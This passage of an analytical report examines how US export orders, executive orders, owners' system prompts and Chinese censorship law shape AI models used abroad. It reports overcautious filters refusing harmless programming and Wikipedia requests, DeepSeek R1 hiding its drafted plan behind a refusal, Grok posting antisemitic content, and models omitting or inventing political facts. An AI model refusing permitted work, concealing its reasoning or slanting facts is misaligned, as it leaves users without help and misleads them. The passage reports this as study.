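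Each explanation suggests a different way for dependent countries to prevent a repeat. If the problem was the safeguards, better filters might be enough. If it was links with China, an ally could offer to vet the organisations that use the model. If it was a quarrel between the administration and one company, foreigners could only use another supplier. The terms on which the order ended centred on a filter and testing, which fits the first explanation best. But Lutnick also wrote on 26 June of assessing "diversion risks", the standard term for controlled technology reaching the wrong hands, which would fit the second explanation too.

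### A stricter filter and new commitments

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter, called a classifier, that Anthropic had trained in collaboration with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine programming and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

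Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this catches more of the dangerous ones. It had already given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model, and the new classifier widened it further. Programmers in Nairobi or Oslo regained access to Fable 5 in July, but a weaker model might have answered some questions that Fable 5 would have answered on 10 June.

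This is a mild case of behaviour risk. The filter applies to Americans too, it concerns computer security, not political views, and users can see when it acts. Still, the company and the US government decided between them what the model would refuse, and their decision also applied to people in other countries. A customer who had only a right of access to "Fable 5" would have had no ground for complaint.

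Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government when it found malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own, more detailed account, Anthropic promised US agencies early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to tell them quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

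None of these commitments is to a foreign government or customer, and none guarantees notice before another shutdown. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, under a rule it introduced before the order. Its commitments to report to US agencies concern threats and patterns of misuse, not customers' ordinary conversations, but a foreign ministry would want to know what a report might contain about its staff.

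### Announcements and actual switching

The order dominated the discussion of AI at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of the most advanced models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). France had just lost access to the models, and he appealed to the United States to share the technology and said that France would put more money into its own AI industry. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he also explored ways for Europeans to use the models through approved "trusted partners".

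Other politicians drew more drastic conclusions, several of which Nolan (2026) collected in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that Europe should race to match the American models if those models are only a few percentage points better. She preferred alliances and smaller models that need less computing power.

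The European Commission published the largest European plan of that month, its technological sovereignty package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, though the Commission has not yet decided how to finance it. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. The case for the package was based on older concerns, though the order may have helped it politically.

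Rival suppliers quickly announced alternatives. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, and advertised that any business could download it and run it anywhere. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as deliberate responses to the order. The order may explain their timing and advertising, but most of the work must have come earlier, because nobody trains and tests a large model in a day or two.

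Mistral, the leading French AI developer, also gained attention. It was reportedly in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion, nearly double that of nine months earlier. Its new marketing chief thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position. But The Next Web pointed out that Mistral still trailed the American companies in capability and number of users.

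Evidence that customers left is much weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the use of its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and lower prices would explain much of it. OpenRouter's customers are also mainly developers who can change models easily, so their choices are a poor guide to those of ministries and hospitals. Momentic's web-visit figures for September, by contrast, still had American chatbots ahead in nearly every country listed, but they would not show whether a company had replaced Claude inside its own software.

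The order ended before many organisations could have tested a replacement for Claude, let alone signed a contract for one. Its main effect on customers may come when contracts expire and buyers ask for a second supplier, which would be too late to appear in market shares from the summer of 2026.

### Was the order justified?

The order's defenders can point to a real danger. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. If a hostile group had learned to get the same help from the public version, the damage could have been serious, and no later order could have undone it. Hoefer considers this argument stronger than critics admit, because a government that waits for proof may act too late.

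Anthropic and the department held intensive talks, the company added a filter, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay days before the letter that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. The company repeated the point on 12 June, but criticised how the government had acted.

Critics mostly attacked that procedure. The department published no criteria for deciding which models are too dangerous to export or when a restriction should end. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and the criteria. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and whether he had followed the process the law sets out for controlling an emerging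 technology. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the government had overstated the added risk and should have released at least some of its evidence. He expected the main result to be more foreign competition.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if other tools offer it too. Anthropic based its defence on the first test. The second would favour the government, but it would also cover other companies' models, and Rozenshtein noted reports in mid-June that officials had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which makes the order look more like the improvised start of a wider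 policy than a campaign against one company.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. If this summary is accurate, it weakens the case for an emergency order, though the researchers may have reached that judgment only after the order.

For allies, the worst feature of the order was that it treated them like adversaries. Washington could have drawn on a Biden administration rule of January 2025 on exports of model weights, which gave 18 close allies preferential access. The Trump administration had rescinded that rule before its main parts took effect. An exception for those countries' citizens would probably not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic would still have had to check everyone's nationality. The list of 26 June showed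 that an exception for named allied organisations using Mythos 5 was feasible, but Semafor and Anthropic both describe the listed organisations as American.

### How much 19 days can prove

The order showed that the US government will cut off an allied country's access to an American model. It did so within hours, without warning, and for reasons unrelated to anything the allies had done. Any plan that assumes this can't happen is now out of date.

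The June 2026 order is poor evidence of how bad a cut-off would be. It applied to only two models from one company, both three days old. ChatGPT, Gemini and the older Claude models kept working, so most people abroad could still use AI, though with some loss of quality. The worst case for a country that relies on American suppliers is an order against all of them. That would do far more harm, and the events of June don't show how likely it is. Washington made demands of Anthropic, but it did not use the cut-off to demand anything from a foreign government.

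The order's short duration may also be a poor guide to how long a future one would last. Americans lost both models along with everyone else, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole US industry. These pressures favoured a quick settlement. If American companies learn to verify nationality, or provide their best models only to approved customers, a future order could leave Americans' access intact. It would then do much less harm to the United States and might last longer.

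### Washington's role since July

The US government also asked OpenAI to limit access to its new GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step.

In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration now decided which companies could use the most advanced models before general release, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of that report, includes the White House's denial, in which an official said that the government gives no approvals, that testing is voluntary, and that companies alone decide when and to whom they release a model. Both accounts could be accurate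 in a narrow sense, because after June a company has good reason to follow a request even when the law doesn't require it to. Lutnick, however, had described the work on Fable 5 as an effort "to analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

An executive order of 2 June had already asked companies to let the government test advanced models before release, and officials spent the summer writing the procedure. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about which models the procedure would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. A week later, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the procedure and that American open-weight models were reportedly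 exempt. While it lasts, the exemption gives a dependent country another reason to prefer open weights.

The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that even American companies struggled to learn how to join the "trusted partner" programme for early access, because nobody outside the administration knew the criteria. A foreign ministry planning to use next year's best model cannot find out whether it will receive the model at the same time as everyone else, months later or not at all.

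The Commerce Department published a rule on remote access in November, but it covers computing power, not models. Data centres abroad that use advanced American chips may now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a second change, also in force since 19 November, which requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. If a government in one of those five countries wanted to run open-weight models at home to protect itself from another cutoff like the one in June, it might first need US permission to buy the chips.

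## American politics and company decisions in American models

The licences and "trusted partner" lists of 2026 govern who may use American models. The US government had already taken an interest in how the models answer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that used the government's buying power against "woke AI" in federal agencies. Two weeks earlier, a change to the written instructions that Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok had been enough to make it post praise of Adolf Hitler. Foreign users had no part in either decision.

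### The executive order on "woke AI"

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
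- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order binds the agencies and applies to companies only through their contracts with those agencies. It states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance. The guidance could exempt national security systems and had to give suppliers some freedom in how they complied.

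This idea of neutrality leans right. The only dogma the order names is DEI, which it takes to include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Its three examples of faulty models are all complaints from the political right. One concerns an image generator, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Nine months earlier, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had warned in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that people define neutrality according to their own culture and ideology, so governments could easily abuse a rule enforcing it. They preferred rules that make companies disclose the choices behind a model.

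A supplier can meet the order's requirement to be open about ideological judgments by revealing its system prompt, specifications or test results, without handing over the model's weights. A company might therefore comply without retraining its model, and the order does not require it to publish what it changed. In 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether a model gives equal help to both sides of an argument. Outsiders can use such a test to look for a slant, but they would need results from before and after July 2025 to connect any change with the order.

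Foreign users would notice no change if suppliers made a separate version for federal customers, but they would get the federal standard too if a supplier trained one model to meet it and sold that model everywhere. Trump hoped for something like the second outcome. He said other countries did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models either, and he urged all American companies to join him in rejecting it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

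Later tests do not settle whether that happened. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which puts models through political role-plays, seven of eight models leaned left, scoring between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.81, but its answers varied so much that this was not significantly different from zero. The benchmark has no earlier round to compare with, and some of the models may be older than the order, so the scores are not evidence that models sold abroad changed.

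### Grok's changed instructions

Grok provides much clearer evidence of a deliberate change, because xAI altered its system prompt several times in 2025 and users saw the results within days. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless conspiracy theory. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok's replies on X, Musk's social network. Around the same time, xAI told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media, according to Fortune (2025).

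Musk also intervened over individual answers, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates", a long-standing worry of his.

Around the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from well-substantiated claims that are "politically incorrect". By 8 July, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

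xAI later gave a different explanation, although that line had looked like the obvious cause. It said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI's engineers experimented with removing instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines (quoted in Willison, 2025). One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which would explain why hostile posts drew hostile replies. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that Grok's training and the material it collects had probably contributed too.

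xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, which is more than many of its competitors do. But if its account is right, anyone who had been checking the published text for changes could have missed the lines that did the damage.

New instructions also did not give Musk precise control. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago, to Grok, using system prompts from different dates to recreate earlier versions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An owner can shift a model's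 politics overnight with a few sentences of instructions, but some answers may move in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Grok 4 came out on 9 July. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces its system prompt, which allowed the model to set aside a user's restrictions on a political question in favour of "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". The executive order issued two weeks later used similar wording. Yet The Brussels Times' *Elon Musk's AI company apologises for 'Hitler' messages sent by Grok model* reports that Grok 4 also seemed to look up Musk's position before answering some questions.

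### How foreign governments responded

Turkey went furthest in acting against Grok. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts on 9 July 2025, after the authorities said the posts insulted President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Prosecutors opened what Daily Sabah called the country's first official investigation of a chatbot. Turkey later blocked Grok's entire account on X. IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* adds that many Turks use software to get around such blocks.

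Poland, which does not block websites as routinely, said the same day that it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's offensive comments about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. By December, France was investigating Grok over alleged Holocaust denial.

A court can keep Grok's posts from people in Turkey, and a regulator may be able to fine xAI, but only xAI could change the model's instructions. It removed the "politically incorrect" line and paused Grok's replies the day before the Turkish court acted. The outcry on X, most of it probably American, is a likelier reason xAI acted so quickly than anything the Turkish or Polish authorities did. xAI might have taken longer to correct a slant that offended only Turks or Poles.

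### Grok in El Salvador's schools

Five months after the "MechaHitler" episode, El Salvador agreed to put Grok in its schools. On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy the model in more than 5,000 public schools within two years to tutor over a million students. President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation". The deal is attractive to a small state like El Salvador because it could hardly have trained a comparable model itself.

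Grok is now one of several products in a wider school reform. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) also names Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as partners in developing the AI tools. The reform started with ten schools in 2024, well before the agreement with xAI, according to *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026). Bukele has said that the reform has spread to more than 1,000 schools and will reach every public school within 18 months (Minero, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, 2026).

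Bukele also announced that students in 171 pilot schools had matched the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. The World Bank, which supports the reform, cautioned that these results did not represent the whole school system. The pilot had run for just over a year when the students sat the test in June 2026, so it must have begun before xAI joined. The schools also received teacher training and new materials, and Bukele himself said that the AI tutors did not deserve all the credit. The results are therefore weak evidence that Grok is an effective tutor, and they are unrelated to its politics.

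El Salvador has little known control over Grok's behaviour. xAI promised to "co-develop" the system with the government and align it with the national curriculum, but did not state in its announcement who writes the system prompt, who approves a new version, or whether the ministry can keep an old one. Neither side appears to have published a contract. The law gives El Salvador's National Artificial Intelligence Agency regulatory and supervisory powers, according to Morrison Foerster's *El Salvador*. A domestic regulator can demand explanations or stop the use of a product, but it cannot retrain a model that xAI hosts.

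El Salvador's government may not have much bargaining power either. Jen Kha, a partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in an interview that the country had introduced Grok in its schools for free (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). If so, Bukele cannot threaten to withhold payment, though he could still threaten to embarrass xAI by dropping its best-known public project. That threat is somewhat more credible because other suppliers exist.

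A new release can change a model's answers without any scandal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July. The average stance score fell from 9.24 to 4.41 in replies to users who presented themselves as strongly liberal, but stayed at 5.05 in replies to moderately liberal users. Only a few dozen replies in each group took a position, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

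El Salvador bans abortion outright, and Bukele has banned "inclusive language" from state schools, so his government clearly cares what pupils hear about such subjects. A school version of Grok may well have instructions to avoid these subjects. But unless the education ministry runs its own tests, it would learn that an answer had changed only if xAI told it or a pupil complained.

### Comparing models from different countries

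Musk's interventions are unusually visible, but researchers have also looked for differences between countries' models that no one announced. The broadest such comparison is by Buyl and colleagues, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. They tested 19 models from eight countries: six American, four Chinese, three Russian, two French, and one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They questioned each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish).

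Answers to direct political questions depend heavily on the wording, so Buyl and colleagues instead asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, one at a time, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They then averaged the ratings for each of 61 labels, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation.

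One dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these averages. A second, running from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11.3%. Models questioned in Western languages tended towards the progressive end. The contrast was sharpest between American models questioned in English and Chinese models questioned in Chinese. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

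Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the American group, with Gemini favouring people associated with equality and sustainability and Grok favouring those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok. The models dated from 2024, before Musk's instructions of 2025. A government that switched from one American supplier to another might get answers with a considerably different slant, but its risk of losing access would stay much the same.

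Buyl and colleagues did not try to find the causes. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for them in post-training. They tested seven small open-weight models, three Western and four Chinese, comparing the raw version of each after its main training with the finished chatbot. They gave the models short accounts of conflicts between two countries, in English, French and Chinese, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. To remove accidental preferences, they swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which had acted less justifiably.

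Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral on China. Post-training moved all three Western models against China in English, cutting the odds of a choice in its favour by a factor of two to eight. Three of the four Chinese models moved in China's favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1, but the other Chinese chatbots ended near neutral or below it, so Qwen's result seems to depend more on its developer than on its country.

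Bladon and Bent's finding is compatible with that of Waight and colleagues, who had shown that scripted articles in the training text can shift a model. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a raw model may have absorbed a slant that a forced choice between two letters does not bring out. Their sample of seven models is also very small. The shift matched the maker's side in six of them, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in eight. Still, if post-training causes much of the slant, a country that runs open weights at home can do something about it.

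A newer study, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller role for the supplier. It tested 11 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea in 16 languages, on 14 subjects such as immigration and climate change. Each model wrote passages for one side, for the other side, and in a neutral tone, and together the models produced almost 74,000 passages. A small statistical classifier learned to tell each model's two sides apart, then measured where its neutral passages fell between them.

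The language of the prompt, mostly in combination with the subject, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where "neutral" fell. The subject alone accounted for 26%, and everything connected with the choice of model accounted for 12%. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. No language was consistently more conservative than another. On this evidence, a ministry in Cairo that replaced ChatGPT with a Chinese or French model would keep much of the slant that comes with asking in Arabic.

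These percentages contradict Buyl and colleagues less than they seem to. Each model supplied its own two sides, so the method measures whether the model's position between them stays the same across languages. A model that made a weak case for one side in every language could still look consistent. In a second test in the same study, which partly covers this gap, another AI model compared the help given to the two sides and judged it unequal in 14.5% of pairs, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models erred in the same direction there, so changing supplier would not remove that imbalance either.

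The wording and translation of the questions limit what anyone can conclude from the study by Amayuelas and colleagues. Only 12% of the variation was systematic, and the rest came from differences among prompts on the same subject in the same language. An AI model translated the phrases, so some of the effect of language may come from the translation. A government comparing suppliers should therefore write many versions of each question in its own language and have native speakers check them.

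### Slant without state direction

Most of these differences can be explained without a political plan. American companies train their models on web text, much of it American, and they have commercial reasons to avoid offending customers. Their caution can itself be a choice about values. In the February tests, for example, Grok 3 took no position on abortion in any of its 150 replies to users who said they were undecided. A sceptic could add that Trump probably would not have signed an order against "woke AI" if American models already followed his politics.

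*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) presented Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with ten personal dilemmas, for users in ten countries and in seven languages, and compared 840 replies with World Values Survey answers from those countries. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local answers on the study's scale. The gap was largest in Nigeria, at 1.85. In Japan, the advice was less individualist than the local answers because it reproduced a traditional stereotype that those answers no longer support. Claude and GPT-5.4 showed almost the same bias, which suggests a common source more than a decision by either company.

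A Nigerian who asks an American model about a marriage or a quarrel with relatives gets advice shaped by foreign values, whether or not the slant was intended. An unintended slant may even do more harm than a political one, because it affects everyday questions where people rarely think to look for bias.

The origin of a slant matters to a government mainly because it affects whether the supplier is willing to correct it. OpenAI has no evident reason to insist on individualist advice in Nigeria, and it might correct the model for a large customer. It would be less free to make a correction that the US government opposed. That government has so far used its purchasing power to influence models' values, and a direct order about private models' answers would probably be hard to defend under the constitutional protection of free speech. But a company that wants federal contracts may adjust its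 model for everyone without such an order. A company can also change its model without pressure from any government, as xAI did with Grok.

The source of a bias also affects when a country should test for it. A model that gives overly individualist advice in March will probably still do so in April, unless the supplier releases a new model, and careful testing before purchase can find the problem. But an owner can rewrite a system prompt at any time, including during an election or a diplomatic dispute. The old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's worst posts were live for 16 hours, and a ministry that checked its schools' AI tutors once a term would almost certainly have missed them.

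## Political controls in Chinese models, as tested in Europe and the United States

The Chinese government controls models' answers by law, while the US government has relied mainly on its purchasing power. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* were issued in July 2023 and took effect that August. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed 2026 study by Pan and Xu, describes the Measures as an extension of China's older internet censorship. The government sets the limits and companies do the censoring. The Cyberspace Administration of China can fine or close companies that censor too little.

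### How the rules reach the weights

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the regulator before it launches any AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies in Slovakia. The company submits 2,000 test questions, and its model must either refuse or keep to the official line on at least 90% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse many ordinary questions that come close to a banned subject.

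The technical details are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, in force since November 2025. Before training, a company samples each source of text and rejects the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the remaining text. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's answers, which includes their politics, as a main measure of quality. For example, the standard suggests keeping a bank of risky questions and training the model further on material that reviewers have approved.

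The standard's 90% requirement applies to the model's output before filtering. A company therefore has to train the controls into the model rather than filter an uncensored one, and the controls remain in any weights it publishes. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company could in principle train a different model for users abroad, but it has little reason to pay for one.

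Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the regulator can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete hard and release models quickly. But the regulator does check, and it reported that during a 2025 campaign the AI company Baichuan had dropped questionable sources of training data and the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

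### Trained refusals and service filters

Researchers can separate trained controls from filters by running a model's weights on their own machines. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study that found censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model across languages, and also in smaller models trained on R1's answers. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike ran R1 without any outside filter and asked it to write programs for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused 45% of the time. In its reasoning, which users can read, it sometimes noted that the group was sensitive and then drafted a detailed plan for the program. In those cases, it replied only that it could not help.

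Companies add filters to their own hosted services, and these block much that has nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which was not a study of censorship, tested models on questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own service but none through an intermediary. Eight of the 20 concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing sensitive. Refusals were rare overall, with only 18 in the main results from 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models.

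In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), another study with no political purpose, filters at Moonshot and Z.ai rejected a set of 1,024 random Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers removed paragraphs until the rest passed. At Moonshot, they had to remove paragraphs on a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged in the 1950s, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist. At Z.ai, removing the paragraph on Cheng was enough. That paragraph also mentions a prostitution charge that he denies, so a filter for sexual content might have blocked it, but such a filter would be unlikely to explain why the paragraph on frigates was blocked.

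Political controls trained into a model can spread further than filters. According to CEPA's summary of a Swedish-funded study, products that other developers had built on Chinese models contained traces of these controls.

### Refusals, omissions and inventions about China

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. For nearly all the models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. All the models tended to refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made much less difference than the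 country of origin.

In the same study, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested. Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range, so this result is stronger evidence about DeepSeek than about Chinese models in general.

The wrong answers took several forms. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model disputed the premise and replied that no official information in China described him as one. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and replied that the government manages the internet according to law. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. This last error may have been unintentional, because decades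 of censorship have kept such names out of much Chinese text, and models tend to make up information about names that rarely appear in their training data. Whether intentional or not, a wrong answer misleads users and gives them less reason to be suspicious than a refusal would.

Two results suggest that the law may have caused these differences, though Pan and Xu say their comparison can't prove cause and effect. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank a great deal on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be surprising if the Chinese models were simply worse or more cautious. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test released before the Measures took effect, also refused least, but it is a single model with academic origins.

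CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, counts how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model agrees with. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models had repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as four American models. That December, it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when tested in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The scores in the two reports are not comparable because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions between them.

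For most dependent countries, the figures for English, Spanish and Arabic matter more than the one for Chinese. Malaysia and Singapore, where many people speak Chinese, are exceptions. Being outside China does not seem to protect Chinese-speaking users much from political controls. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots in Chinese, using accounts set to New York, and all three kept to Beijing's official narratives.

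### Answers about Estonia, Ukraine and everywhere else

Governments in Tallinn or Nairobi are likely to care more about a chatbot's answers on their own affairs than about its answers on the Chinese dissident Wei Jingsheng. European testers have examined answers of the first kind.

In 2023 Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said on French television that former Soviet republics had no effective status under international law, which called Estonia's statehood into question. When Estonian intelligence officers asked DeepSeek about the remark in Chinese and English, it avoided the subject, often replying that it could not answer. One reply in Chinese was that Lu's remarks had been misunderstood, with no explanation of which remarks. Western models summarised the interview and the Baltic states' reactions. The case appears in *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, part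 of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 report.

The service also asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine. Although the question did not mention China, about 80% of the answer consisted of China's official positions. When asked about the killings of civilians in Bucha, DeepSeek described the international investigations but added that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. It would not answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there. An Estonian official who used DeepSeek for a briefing on the war might read nothing false, but would learn more about Chinese diplomacy than about the attack.

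The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service published examples without saying how many questions it had asked or how it had judged the answers, so it is hard to know how typical the examples are. It also relied on DeepSeek's descriptions of its own guidelines, and a model can easily produce false ones. The same doubt applies to a test by the China Media Project, a research group, which got Alibaba's Qwen3 to produce what looked like its instructions. The instructions for questions about China included keeping the answer "positive and constructive", while those for questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium called for neutrality.

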